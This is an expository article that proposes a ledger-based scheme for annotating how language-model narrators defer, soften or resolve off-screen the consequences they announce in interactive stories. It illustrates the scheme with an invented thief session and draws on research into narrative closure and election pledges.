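# Annotating deferred and off-screen consequences in long interactive stories told by language models

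## What deferred and off-screen consequences are

In an interactive story told by a language model, a person types what a character does and the model writes what happens next. The form comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which one participant, the Game Master, describes the world, plays everyone the players meet, and decides the results of what they attempt. Developers have begun to automate this job. *CriticaLLM* (2026), which presents a fully automated Game Master, lists the duties as inventing an engaging story, running the game by its rules, and adapting to the players' actions while making sure the players also follow the rules.

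The *narrator* is the language model telling the story. A *turn* is one player input and the narrator's reply to it, and a *session* is the complete run of turns that an annotator reads as one unit. According to *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each reply both reacts to what the player just did and steers the story toward later events. An annotator can check the reaction immediately, but can only tell some turns later whether the steering led anywhere.

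Actions in these stories usually have consequences. A thief who robs someone powerful can expect to be pursued. *Softening* means making the consequence of an action milder than the story had established. A narrator can do this openly, for example by having guards it introduced as murderous let the thief off with a lecture. It can also soften a story by never imposing the consequence, which leaves no mild sentence for an annotator to point to.

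### A warning that never comes true

In an invented session of four turns, the player's character is a thief. On turn 1, the thief climbs through a skylight into the counting house of a moneylender named Varga and leaves with a strongbox. The narrator makes the box heavy and has a clerk glimpse the thief's face. On turn 2, the thief asks a fence for news and learns that Varga has hired collectors, who will come at the new moon. On turn 3, the player decides to hide for two weeks in a rented room. The narrator describes rain, a nosy landlady, and a moon that thins to nothing and returns as a sliver. On turn 4, the thief goes to the market, where a stranger mutters that Varga has not forgotten and the collectors are coming.

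| Turn | The reply, coded alone | The reply, coded with earlier turns in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes: the theft works, at some risk | Passes |
| 2 | Passes: the robbery now has a price | Passes, and commits the story to a date |
| 3 | Passes: the player asked for a quiet fortnight | The date goes by and nobody comes |
| 4 | Passes: the danger is vivid | The warning again, in place of the collectors |

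A coder who saw only turn 4 might even score it as harsh, because the problem only shows across several replies. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, describe a broader version of this problem as a common failure of open-ended interaction, in which the story sounds good turn by turn but never progresses. Their software looks for recycled choices and near-identical summaries, and forces a new development when it finds them. But a plot can progress while one threat in it does not. If the thief falls in love at the market and joins a smuggling crew, the session has progressed by any ordinary measure, even though the collectors are still on the road.

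The fence's line on turn 2 is an *announcement*, a passage that commits the story to a later consequence, either outright or on some condition. The new moon is its *trigger*, the event, condition or date that makes the consequence due. Turn 3 is the *due point* because the trigger is met there and the narrator could have sent the collectors. The thief is still in the city and has done nothing to call them off. *Delivery* would mean that the collectors arrive and something in the story changes as a result, such as the thief losing the silver or a finger.

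### Deferral, pacing, foreshadowing and off-screen resolution

*Deferral* means postponing an announced consequence past its due point. Turn 3 defers the collectors' arrival. If they had kicked in the door on the night of the new moon, the turn would have delivered the consequence. Four turns are too few to tell whether the consequence is missing or only late. The failure that matters is *indefinite deferral*, which requires that a further span, the tracking window, has also run out, that delivery was possible, and that the story gives no adequate reason for the delay.

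*Pacing* is the control of when events arrive, and it often involves delay. Suppose a flood carries off the bridge on the night of the new moon, the thief sees the collectors' fires on the far bank, and the collectors cross by boat two turns later. They are late, but the story gives a reason for the delay and brings the threat closer in the meantime. The mutter in the market on turn 4 neither explains the delay nor brings the threat closer.

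*Foreshadowing* hints at something without committing the story to it. If the narrator had mentioned on turn 1 that several names in Varga's account book were struck through in red, a reader might feel uneasy, and might later see the detail as a clue. But nobody could say on turn 1 what event it would lead to, or when. Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, treat a setup as foreshadowing only if a reader can recognise it as deliberate after seeing the payoff. Their example is the boot that vanishes from Sir Henry's hotel room in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, which seems merely odd until the reader learns that someone stole it to give the hound a scent. Anyone who hears the fence's warning knows, without hindsight, what should happen and on which night.

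In an *off-screen resolution*, the narrator settles the announced consequence outside the narrated scene and then reports it, skips over it or merely implies it. On turn 4 the landlady might mention that some men called while the thief was out, that she gave them a few coins, and that they seemed satisfied. In an on-screen resolution, the men would come while the thief was in, and the player would have to pay, fight or run. Summary is an ordinary tool of storytelling. The simulation engine in *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, plays scenes of interaction in full and briefly summarizes the uneventful gaps between them in neutral terms. Summary becomes a problem when it replaces the eventful part. Even then, the consequence can be severe. If the thief comes home to a burnt room and an empty hiding place, the collectors have done serious harm without ever appearing.

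### Why an announcement creates an expectation

In an 1889 letter, Anton Chekhov told a young playwright never to put a loaded rifle on the stage unless it was going to go off, because "It's wrong to make promises you don't mean to keep." He repeated this advice to young playwrights in several versions, mainly to get them to cut whatever had no use in the story. The remark about promises also applies to narrators, and it applies more strongly to an announcement than to a gun, because the audience has to guess who will fire a rifle on a wall and at whom, while the fence has named the collectors, their employer and the date.

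The rule has exceptions, including some in Chekhov's own work. *The Cherry Orchard* has two loaded firearms that nobody fires, which suits a play about people who fail to act. Interactive stories add another exception, because the author no longer controls everything that happens. If the player returns the strongbox to Varga on turn 3 with an apology, the collectors have no reason to come.

In *Narrative Closure* (2007), the philosopher Noël Carroll identifies closure as the feeling of finality that arises when all the salient questions raised by a narrative have been answered. Klauk, Köppe and Onea reconstruct his account in detail in *More on narrative closure* (2016). Presiding macro-questions hold a reader's attention across all or most of a story. The reader also needs answers to smaller micro-questions to make sense of the answers to the macro-questions. Both kinds arise mainly because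 something happens and the reader wants to know what it will cause. Klauk and colleagues give the example of a couple who elope on a winter night through woods with wolves in them. The story is over if the two fall into a frozen pond and die, but not if the narrator stops when they hear the wolves howl and hear her father as well.

The robbery is a cause of this kind. Even without turn 2, a reader would wonder whether Varga will get his silver back, and after the fence's warning the reader also knows when to expect an answer. How much the answer matters depends on the session. If the presiding question is whether the thief gets out of the city rich and alive, the ending hardly makes sense until the reader knows what happened to the collectors. If the session has moved on to a war, the story may, on Carroll's account, be able to close without revealing what happened to them. A record of announcements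 has to be stricter, because a player who robs ten moneylenders and hears ten idle threats has played a softened story, even if the war ends well.

An expectation can also end without being fulfilled. Klauk, Köppe and Weskott describe a view on which texts with closure either fulfil the reader's expectations or make clear that they will not be fulfilled, while texts without closure leave them unfulfilled but still in place. If Varga dies of fever before the new moon and his heirs burn his books, the player knows that the collectors are not coming. An annotator might call that outcome soft because it may be too convenient, but it does resolve the expectation. Turn 4 instead repeats the warning, so the player still expects the collectors while the thief suffers no consequence.

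Carroll accepts that a story can leave out closure for good reason. He points to art films of the 1960s that withheld it to say something about the meaninglessness of life, and he thinks *Last Year at Marienbad* is no worse for lacking it. But he calls the careless treatment of a character named Frankie's plight in *The Squid and the Whale* a blemish. He also allows, drawing on Hume, that holding back an outcome can build anticipation. So the collectors' absence is not enough by itself to count as softening. A narrator telling a story about dread could have good reason to keep them out of sight for a very long time. The annotator should look for some sign of that purpose in the text, because otherwise a threat the narrator forgot could be mistaken for one withheld on purpose.

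### How far models soften stories

The strongest recent evidence that models steer away from harm and conflict comes from Zhang and colleagues. They froze 40 stories and scripts a little past the middle, gave the characters to six models released in 2026, and let each story run on with no module directing the plot. The human author had resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 originals. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which the characters kept their goals, avoided irreversible moves and waited. When a character's profile called for crossing a line, such as by force, theft or deception, the model chose something weaker about one time in five. Other studies of role-play have found similar tendencies. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a bias toward benevolent answers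 shrinks but does not disappear when a model plays a persona, and that models cannot fully play malicious personas. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026), summarising another group's tests, reports that models play characters steadily less faithfully as the characters go from virtuous to villainous. These findings concern characters, and a narrator has a different job. In the replays, separate models decided the consequences of each action, and because Zhang and colleagues never swapped those models for others, nobody knows how much they contributed to the standstills. The study also had only one human continuation of each story for comparison. The replays were lower in mood than the originals and the characters were cooler toward each other, mostly in the scripts, whose originals end happily, so the finding is better evidence of avoidance than of kindness.

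Stories that a model writes in one go, with no player, follow a different pattern. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, collected 11,800 stories from gpt-4o-mini, a model now well out of date, and found that nearly all of them had the same plot, in which someone in a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found friendlier relationships in models' science fiction than in human writers'. In *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), characters written by models reached a definite conclusion more often than characters written by people. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured something close to Carroll's open questions. After each sentence of a story, they had a model write 100 possible endings, and they defined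 the tension at that point as the share that didn't match the real ending. After a local peak, *New Yorker* stories kept 52 percent of the tension on average over the next stretch of text, compared with 23 percent for stories by leading models. This measures predictability, so a story with low tension can still be brutal.

So the models left tensions open when they played characters and settled them too quickly when they wrote alone. The first habit would keep Varga's collectors on the road forever, and the second could have them paid off while the thief was out. It remains an open question which habit is stronger when a model narrates for a live player. These habits may not be unique to models. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) notes that human crowd-workers show similar biases in their stories, and that studies conflict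 on how far models fall short of human authors.

A consequence may also be missing because the model lost track of it. Yun and colleagues cut story summaries off just before a known payoff and had models write the next sentence. On a scale where 1 means the sentence matched the payoff, 0.5 means it was neutral and 0 means it contradicted it, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.569 with ordinary prompting and 0.911 when software kept a list of pending setups and supplied the payoff that had come due. Many of these setups threaten nobody, so a narrator that drops the collectors may be losing track of setups in general.

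A literature search found no published coding scheme for exactly this task, which is to record the harms a narrator announces during play and follow each one to its end. The closest is Yun and colleagues' structure of foreshadow, trigger and payoff, but they built it to guide generation and drew their examples from summaries of finished books. They included a setup and its payoff only if verifier models accepted both, so their collection contains only promises that an author kept. Ma and colleagues' benchmark, NCP-Bench, audits live sessions, but against commitments fixed before play begins, whereas the fence gave his warning during play. The sense of "trigger" used for the new moon follows Yun and colleagues. The due point, the tracking window and the treatment of off-screen resolution are proposals that combine parts of several methods and have not yet been tested on a large body of sessions.

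## Deciding which announcements to record

The *ledger* is an annotator's record of a narrator's announcements, with one entry for each announcement and its status at every turn. A long session can contain hundreds of ominous sentences, but most don't commit the narrator to anything. If an annotator recorded them all, almost any session would seem to contain many broken promises.

Political scientists who check whether parties keep their election promises have a similar problem, because manifestos contain many sentences that only sound like promises. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, count a statement as a pledge only if it commits a party to one specific action or outcome and researchers can later determine whether it happened. Firm wording matters less, so "we support" can qualify as well as "we will" if the support is unequivocal.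 "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" doesn't qualify, because no evidence could settle whether the government did it. The published version of the study, by Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017), covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, so promises can be counted on a large scale.

### The admission test

The test proposed here adapts that idea to stories. An annotator opens an entry only if the text so far answers four questions:

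- What harm or cost will follow?
- Who will bear it?
- What event, condition or date will make it due?
- Does the announcement come from a source with authority over the story?

The harm is definite enough if the annotator can write one line describing a scene that would count as delivery. "The collectors will come for the silver" meets this test, but "You'll regret this" doesn't, because almost any later misfortune could count as the regret. The harm can be non-physical, such as losing money, a friend's trust or a place on the last ship out, and it can fall on someone other than the player's character. If the thief hides in the rented room and the landlady could lose her licence for it, that is a consequence of the thief's action. The text can leave the trigger unstated, but the annotator must be able to infer one and write it down.

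The ledger excludes promised rewards, but they are worth keeping in a separate list. A narrator that fails to follow through on rewards as often as harms probably has a general problem with forgetting.

*Promise theory*, a formal account of promises between agents, breaks a promise into similar parts. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) lists the promiser, the promisee, the body of the promise and the interval in which the promiser should keep it, among other features. These features are independent of trust, and users of the theory need a separate way to judge a promise's credibility before they can use it. In a story, annotators can judge credibility with the question about authority.

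### Narration, characters' threats and atmosphere

What the narrator states directly is normally true in the story. If the narrator tells the player that the poison on the blade kills in three days, the annotator can open an entry immediately. Characters can lie, boast or be wrong, even though the same model writes their lines, so what they say needs some support before the annotator records it.

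The annotator records the fence's warning on turn 2, even though it comes from a character, because he would plausibly know what he is reporting, he has no apparent reason to lie, and nothing in the narration casts doubt on him. A drunk who loses to the thief at cards and shouts that he'll have the thief's ears by morning makes the harm, the victim and the deadline clear, but he may be bluffing. The annotator records a character's threat in the ledger only if the text has already given some reason to think the speaker is able and willing to carry it out. Otherwise the threat goes on a *watch list* outside the ledger. If the narration on the next turn shows the drunk waiting outside the inn with a knife, the annotator opens a ledger entry on that turn.

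The annotator has to make this decision when the threat appears. An annotator who waits until the morning has passed and the thief still has both ears can easily conclude that the drunk was bluffing, and the same reasoning would excuse every threat the narrator forgot. The watch list should also be reviewed separately. If thirty villains make threats and all of them turn out to be harmless, the narrator has softened the story, even if every consequence recorded in the ledger occurred.

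Annotators leave atmospheric description out of both lists. "A cold wind came off the canal and the lamps guttered" may frighten the player, but it specifies no harm, victim or trigger.

### Grades of commitment

Announcements differ in how tightly they bind the narrator. The annotator records a grade along with each entry and doesn't change it later.

| Grade | Clear example | Borderline case | Ruling on the borderline case |
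|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | "The collectors will come at the new moon." | "They'll be here before the snow melts." | Dated. The thaw is the trigger. |
| Conditional | "Set foot in the Salt Quarter again and the wardens will brand you." | "Thieves lose a hand in this city." | Conditional. The rule covers the thief, and getting caught is the obvious condition. |
| Undated but definite | "The bite has gone bad. You're going to lose that leg." | "Varga always collects." | Undated if the speaker is talking about the stolen strongbox. A hint if it is a general remark about his business. |
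| Hint only | "Red ink runs through several names in the account book." | "The last man who robbed Varga turned up in the canal." | A hint, which the annotator marks as an implied threat. |

Only the dated, conditional and undated grades get entries. Hints go on the watch list with the possible bluffs.

A conditional announcement may never take effect. If the thief stays out of the Salt Quarter for the rest of the session, the wardens don't brand the thief, and the narrator has broken no promise. An undated announcement is harder to handle because the annotator must choose a trigger. For the infected leg, it might be the thief's next visit to a surgeon or the third day without one. The annotator records the trigger when opening the entry, because someone choosing it afterwards could pick a moment that made the narrator look punctual or late.

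The sentence about the body in the canal is the hardest case in the table. It describes a clear harm, but one that happened to someone other than the thief. The reader has to infer that Varga will do it again, though the thief is obviously the next candidate.

### Repeated, compound and player-made announcements

On turn 4 a stranger in the market mutters that the collectors are coming. The annotator adds this line to the existing entry for the fence's warning as a reminder, because the collectors' arrival would satisfy both. If the annotator counted each repetition as a new announcement, a narrator that repeated one warning ten times would appear to have made ten promises. Thomson and colleagues use the same rule for pledges by different parties, calling two pledges similar if fulfilling one would at least partly fulfill the other. If one party promises to cut a tax rate from 20 to 15 percent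 and another promises to cut it to 17.5 percent, they count the promise once in their main statistical models.

A repeated announcement can also change the terms. If the stranger says that the collectors will now come at the full moon, the annotator notes the new date but keeps the old one. Otherwise, a narrator could avoid ever being late by moving the date each time it arrived. A good reason for the change may excuse the delay, but the annotator judges that separately. The annotator also keeps the original severity. If the fence says the collectors will take a hand and a later character expects only a stern word, the annotator still judges the outcome against the loss of a hand.

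Thomson and colleagues insist on "one specific action or outcome", which also suggests how to record compound threats. "They'll take back the silver and burn the fence's shop" becomes two entries, since either could happen without the other and different people would suffer. "They'll have the silver or your hand" is one entry, because either loss fulfills it. "They'll take the silver, and if you run they'll take your hand" becomes an undated announcement and a conditional one. Splitting can make a single forgotten visit count as two or three broken promises, so entries from the same sentence should share a group number that lets an analyst also count them as one.

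Players also make announcements, sometimes to escape a consequence already announced. Ma and colleagues describe a story in which the only key is inside a locked room, and the player insists, "I already took the key yesterday". In their benchmark, the narrator may block or redirect what a player attempts, but must acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome. An annotator can likewise treat a player's claim about the story as a proposal until the narrator accepts it. If the player writes that the thief swears to repay Varga by Friday or forfeit a thumb, and Varga replies, "Friday, then," the entry opens with Varga's reply. If he laughs and throws the thief out, there is no entry. Similarly, a player who writes that Varga called off the collectors yesterday has not cancelled anything. Annotators should watch for narrators who accept such claims, because Ma and colleagues think models often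 give way to players even when established facts contradict them. A player's own threat to burn down a mill is not recorded, since the player decides whether to carry it out.

### Why the payoff cannot decide what counts as a setup

Yun and colleagues use a Foreshadow-Trigger-Payoff triple. The *foreshadow* is a setup that leaves something to explain or resolve, the *trigger* is the condition that must hold before the resolution makes sense, and the *payoff* is the event that resolves it. In their example from *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the foreshadow is Sir Henry's missing boot. The trigger comes when the investigation uncovers the hound and shows that the villain, Stapleton, needed something with Sir Henry's scent on it. The payoff reveals why someone stole the boot. Including the trigger lets them distinguish a payoff that comes too early from one that never comes.

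To build a dataset of such setups and payoffs, Yun and colleagues turned to BookSum, a collection of human-written book summaries, because whole novels are very long and full of distracting detail. They worked in three stages. GPT-4.1 first read the summaries and proposed pairs of sentences, one with a setup and one with its payoff. At this stage they tolerated weak candidates in order to miss as few good ones as possible. A verifier model then compared the text around the two sentences and rejected pairs whose connection was metaphorical, merely anticipatory or unsupported. Finally, two verifier models independently judged each remaining pair on four criteria:

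- The setup introduces something concrete that the text does not fully explain or resolve at that point.
- The payoff adds new information that fulfils, resolves or reinterprets the setup.
- The setup and the payoff are in different sentences, with a non-trivial stretch of story between them.
- A reader could reasonably take the setup for deliberate foreshadowing only in hindsight, after seeing the payoff.

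A pair was kept only if both models accepted it on all four criteria, which left 629 pairs from 148 books. Objects such as the boot account for 48.2 percent of the setups and events for 35.3 percent. Speech acts, the category closest to the fence's warning, make up only 9.7 percent, or about 61 pairs.

An annotator reading turn 2 could apply only the setup criterion, because the payoff and interval criteria both require a payoff. Taken literally, the hindsight criterion would even exclude the fence's warning, which needs no hindsight.

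The larger problem is that the method misses promises that were never kept. In the thief's session, GPT-4.1 would find a warning on turn 2 but no arrival to pair it with, so it would propose nothing. A dataset built this way can test whether a model writes a payoff that is known to be due, but it can't show how often narrators fail to write one.

After each new scene, Yun and colleagues' story-writing software extracts any new setups and adds them to a list of pending ones, before the rest of the story exists. This approach is more useful for a ledger, which also has to be built as the story unfolds, but they describe the step only briefly and give no criteria for which setups to add.

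Other researchers look for broken promises directly. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to scan finished stories for consistency errors, including abandoned plot elements such as "promised revelations or confrontations that never occur". *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for simulating literary worlds, includes a rubric for scoring whether a story abandons threads it has set up, and the evaluator receives the complete sequence of scene summaries. Either method could catch the missing collectors. But the evaluator has already read how the story turned out when it decides whether a setup was important enough to need resolving. Calculating how often the narrator keeps its promises also requires both the kept and the broken ones, but a list of abandoned elements includes only the broken ones, and Yun and colleagues' dataset includes only the kept ones.

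### Opening entries without sight of later turns

The annotator should read one turn at a time, open any new entries, and lock them before seeing the next turn. Software should hide the later turns, and the annotator should be someone who has not already read the session.

Knowing the outcome can lead an annotator to record too many announcements or too few. If the collectors arrive and murder somebody, the annotator may start to see the red ink in the account book as an announcement. If they never arrive, the annotator may dismiss what the fence said as gossip. Both mistakes make the narrator appear more reliable. An annotator who is looking for failures can make the opposite mistake and count every unexplained detail as a broken promise.

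Researchers in related fields take similar precautions. Ma and colleagues' rule of *future-sight isolation* limits the list of facts at the start of a story to what the player's character could observe at that point. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), which concerns forecasts of real events, describes a verification step that records the date of an announcement separately from the date of the event and discards any evidence first published after a cut-off. A ledger entry likewise needs separate fields for the turn of the announcement and the turn of delivery. The annotator leaves the delivery field blank when opening the entry.

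Recording announcements as they appear also means annotators have less to remember. To test their checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 inconsistencies in 200 stories and asked two professional web novelists to read each story in full and find them. The novelists found fewer than one in five. They earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so haste may explain some of the misses, and the planted errors covered many kinds of inconsistency besides dropped threats. Still, it would be risky to expect an annotator at turn 80 to remember what a ferryman said on turn 6.

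Annotators will sometimes notice on turn 9 that they should have opened an entry on turn 3. They can add it, but should mark it as late so that an analyst can recalculate the results without it.

### Strict and loose admission

Even with a written test, annotators will disagree about what belongs in the ledger. When nine researchers working with Thomson and colleagues independently coded part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto, agreement between pairs of coders on what counted as a pledge averaged 74 percent. When seven researchers judged from shared evidence whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges fully, partially or not at all, agreement averaged 93 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lower one also counts against a pair any pledges that only other coders picked. The gap is still plausible, and it may well be wider for stories, because a party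 generally wants voters to notice its promises, while a storyteller often has good reason to be indirect.

Under strict admission, annotators record only what the text states outright, so they can point to a sentence that supports each entry. But the ledger then leaves out the body in the canal and much of the menace in good fiction, because these are only implied. A narrator that threatened only by implication could drop every threat and still have a perfect record, since none of the threats would have been recorded.

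A looser standard for what to record catches those threats but also adds many false alarms. Suppose a narrator makes ten plain announcements and delivers eight, so that 20 percent go unfulfilled. A more generous annotator of the same story also records twenty hints, five of which lead to something. Now 17 of the 30 entries are unfulfilled, or 57 percent. Many of those extra failures would also be unfair to count. The red ink in the account book may have been there only to make the player uneasy, in which case it needed no later consequence.

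The choice may matter less than this example suggests. Naurin (2014) applied three common definitions of an election promise to Sweden and found that the choice of definition did not significantly change the results on how well governments kept their promises. But voters and opponents can remind governments of what they said, while a player may not notice when a narrator drops an implied threat. Whether narrators drop implied threats more often than explicit ones is an open question.

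It is safer to use strict admission for the main count and track the implied threats on the watch list separately. An analyst can then calculate the result with and without them. If the two results are close, the choice of rule made little difference in those sessions. If the narrator follows through on nearly every consequence it announces plainly but almost none that it only implies, the strict count alone would leave out most of the softening.

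## Keeping the ledger turn by turn

After opening an entry, the annotator follows it until something settles it or the session ends. Much of this work is noticing that nothing happened. On the night of the new moon, for example, the narrator describes rain and a nosy landlady, and nothing in the reply reminds the reader of the collectors. So after every turn, the annotator checks each unsettled entry to decide whether the reply has changed it.

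### What an entry contains

The form proposed here has eight main fields. The example comes from a 60-turn version of the thief's session, in which the fence gives his warning on turn 18 and the new moon falls on turn 24.

| Field | The collectors' entry, as opened on turn 18 |
|---|---|
| Quotation and turn | "Varga's hired collectors. They'll come at the new moon." (The fence, turn 18) |
| Harm | The collectors come to take the silver back by force |
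| Bearer | The thief |
| Severity | 2 |
| Trigger | The new moon |
| Due point | Blank for now |
| Status | Pending |
| Evidence | The fence's words |

The annotator also notes the grade of commitment, any group number, and each turn on which someone repeats the announcement. Severity is 1 for a nuisance such as a small fine, 2 for a serious loss that the bearer could recover from, 3 for a permanent loss, and 4 for death. The annotator rates the announced harm when opening the entry and rates the outcome separately if it comes. The scale is coarse because it only has to show whether the outcome was clearly milder than the announced harm.

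Every change of status needs a quotation and a turn number as evidence. Ma and colleagues instruct the models that audit their benchmark not to accept a character's statement automatically as fact, and not to treat talk of plans or imminent events as evidence that they have happened. Human annotators could follow the same rules. A rumour that the collectors have reached the city gate therefore wouldn't count as their arrival. The benchmark's software also keeps outdated facts and marks them as no longer true. Annotators should keep old statuses in the same way, so that anyone can look up an entry's status on any turn.

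### Statuses and the rules for changing them

An entry has one of seven statuses at any time.

| Status | When the annotator assigns it |
|---|---|
| Pending | On opening the entry. It stays pending until the trigger occurs or something ends the threat. |
| Due | The trigger has occurred and the narrator could deliver the harm. |
| Delivered | The announced consequence happens, is about as severe as announced or worse, and changes the state of the story. |
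| Delivered in weaker form | The consequence happens and costs the bearer something, but clearly less than announced. |
| Cancelled by the player | Something the player did removes the threat, and the narrator's text accepts this. |
| Withdrawn by the narrator | The narrator ends the threat at no cost to the bearer, and nothing the player did explains it. |
| Open at close | The session ends while the entry is still pending or due. |

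Usually an entry goes from pending to due and then to one of the outcomes, but it can skip a step. If the collectors arrive two nights early, the annotator marks the entry as delivered and notes that it was early. If the thief is at sea on the night of the new moon, the entry stays pending until the collectors could plausibly reach the ship or the thief comes ashore. There is no "late" status. An entry can be due for one turn or forty, so the annotator needs a separate rule, the tracking window, to decide when the wait has become indefinite deferral.

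Whether a consequence was weakened or withdrawn depends on whether the bearer lost anything. If the collectors take half the silver and leave, the narrator has delivered a weaker consequence. If they arrive but leave peacefully with nothing, the narrator has withdrawn it. A player can also defeat a threat after it arrives. Suppose the collectors break down the door, but the thief fights them off and flees the city. The fence promised only that they would come for the silver, and they did, so the annotator marks the entry as delivered and notes that the player prevented the loss.

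To mark an entry as cancelled by the player, the annotator must be able to cite both the player's action and the narrator's acceptance of it. Repaying Varga would qualify if he takes the money. If the player merely claims that Varga called off the collectors yesterday and the narrator goes along with it, the annotator marks the entry as withdrawn by the narrator, because no action in the story accounts for the change. A lenient narrator could still let players cancel everything with little effort, for instance by having Varga forgive the robbery after one apology. The annotator should therefore record what the player had to do or give up for each cancellation, so that someone can later check whether it was always trivial.

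Narrators sometimes undo a consequence after delivering it. If a man is hanged on turn 40 but walks into a tavern on turn 50 and says the rope was weak, the annotator changes the status from "delivered" to "withdrawn by the narrator" and keeps the earlier status in the record. If the player had bribed the hangman, the annotator would instead mark the entry "cancelled by the player", because the player's action would explain the man's survival.

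An entry that is open at close also keeps its last status. The Salt Quarter threat, for example, would still be pending if the thief never went there. An entry that had been due for half the session would be much more serious, and an analyst couldn't tell the two apart from "open at close" alone.

### A ledger of sixty turns

The longer session contains six passages that an annotator might consider recording. Only four of them belong in the ledger.

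| Passage | Opened | Due | What happens | Result at turn 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Varga's collectors will come at the new moon | 18 | 24 | Characters repeat the warning on turns 29, 37 and 52, but nobody comes | Open at close, last status due |
| 2. "Steal again and lose a hand" | 16 | 31 | The watch catches the thief with a stolen purse. On turn 33, a magistrate imposes a small fine and a warning | Delivered in weaker form |
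| 3. A cut will fester unless someone cleans it | 13 | Never | The player cleans and stitches it on turn 15 | Cancelled by the player |
| 4. A raven settles at the window | Watch list only, 21 | None | Nothing comes of it | No status |
| 5. The thief's brother will hang on market day | 30 | 40 | Market day passes without news. On turn 44, a letter reports that the king has pardoned him | Withdrawn by the narrator, off-screen |
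| 6. The harbourmaster promises a reward | Reward list only, 9 | None | He pays on turn 20 | No status |

The collectors' entry is due from turn 24 until the session ends 36 turns later. The repeated warnings don't change when it became due. They do make it less likely that the model lost track of the threat, which it still mentioned on turn 52, though it could have lost track of the date.

The second entry is a borderline case. The fine (severity 1) is clearly milder than the loss of a hand (severity 3), but the thief still pays a few coins. If the magistrate had given only the warning, the annotator would have marked the entry as withdrawn by the narrator. If he had added that the thief really would lose a hand for the next theft, the annotator would have opened a new conditional entry, because the old one is settled and the new threat depends on another theft.

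The festering cut shows how a player can properly escape a consequence. The narrator said what would prevent the infection, the player did it, and the narrator described the wound closing cleanly. The thief did nothing like this for the brother. If the thief had sent a petition to the king on turn 35 and the letter had mentioned it, the annotator would have marked the hanging as cancelled by the player. The annotator uses a separate field to record that the pardon happened off-screen, because a narrator can deliver a harm off-screen as well as withdraw one.

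By the end, three of the four announced harms should have happened, but the narrator has delivered none of them at full strength. It did deliver the only reward it promised, though one reward is too few to rule out forgetting as the explanation.

### Fulfilment codes from research on election pledges

Three existing designs cover parts of this scheme. The simplest, used by Thomson and colleagues, grades election pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled. According to *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which presents software for auditing Greek legislation, two recent datasets for training models to check promises use the similar labels "fulfilled", "partially fulfilled" and "broken". The status "delivered in weaker form" adapts the middle grade.

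The lowest grade is too broad for an interactive story. An annotator using only these labels would have to call three of the thief's four entries broken, because the collectors never came, the cut never festered and the brother never hanged. But the player prevented the infection, the narrator cancelled the hanging, and nobody resolved the threat from the collectors. The ledger therefore divides the lowest grade by who ended the threat, if anyone did.

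The Greek software uses its own labels: fulfilled, deferred and contradicted. "Deferred" covers laws that leave their implementation to further executive orders, which the government may never issue. A narrator can similarly defer a consequence by adding preparatory steps. If Varga signs an order on turn 29 and his men saddle their horses on turn 37, the thief has still lost nothing. The entry stays due in the ledger, and the annotator checks it again on the next turn.

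Thomson and colleagues also analyse pledges to keep things as they are separately from pledges to change something, because they expect parties to keep most pledges of the first kind. A party can fulfil a pledge not to raise a tax by doing nothing. Stories contain similar promises, such as "Keep paying and Varga will leave you alone." An uneventful session would fulfil this promise automatically, so including it would make an inactive narrator look reliable. The ledger instead records the corresponding threat, that Varga will come if the payments stop, which the narrator can carry out only by making something happen.

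The same study controls for how long a government lasted, because a short-lived government has less time to keep its word. The due point similarly lets an analyst see how much time a narrator had to deliver a consequence. The narrator had 36 turns after the due point to send the collectors, but would have had only two if the new moon had fallen on turn 58.

### NSTAgent's list of future requirements

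A pledge code describes how a promise turned out, but an annotator also needs a way to track promises while the story is still going. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) presents NSTAgent, software that does this for novels. A language model writes the novel one chapter at a time, with no player involved. Before each chapter, the model receives an outline and a structured record of the story so far, and it can look up earlier chapters.

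The record has three parts: the current state of each character, important past events, and *future requirements*, or obligations that later chapters must fulfil. Wan and Chen give a planted clue and a promised confrontation as examples, and cite Carroll's account of closure as one basis for the idea. When the model finishes a chapter, it submits a single update, which can replace a character's description, add past events or requirements, and resolve requirements that the chapter has fulfilled. Each requirement has a short fixed name, or key, so the model can refer to it without rewording it.

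The rule for updating the list of requirements is

*Fₜ* = (*Fₜ₋₁* ∪ *Aₜ*) ∖ *Rₜ*

where *Fₜ* is the list after chapter *t*, *Aₜ* contains the requirements the model adds and *Rₜ* contains those it resolves. In other words, the software takes the old list, adds the new requirements and deletes the resolved ones.

If a narrator used this method in the thief's session, it would add the threatened amputation on turn 16 and the collectors on turn 18, and would probably delete the amputation after the magistrate's ruling on turn 33. By turn 60, only the collectors would be left. That list would be a good reminder for the narrator, but it would no longer show that a fine had replaced the amputation or that the hanging had never happened. An annotator needs to keep settled entries because they contain most of the evidence of softening.

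One of Wan and Chen's case studies includes a failure much like the missing collectors. They had NSTAgent and a simpler system, which relied on a summary that the model rewrote after every chapter, each write a fantasy novel from the same outline. In the simpler system's version, the villains vow in chapter 7 to wait for the heroes "at every facet" and then never reappear. NSTAgent created 16 requirements for its version and had resolved all of them by the last chapter.

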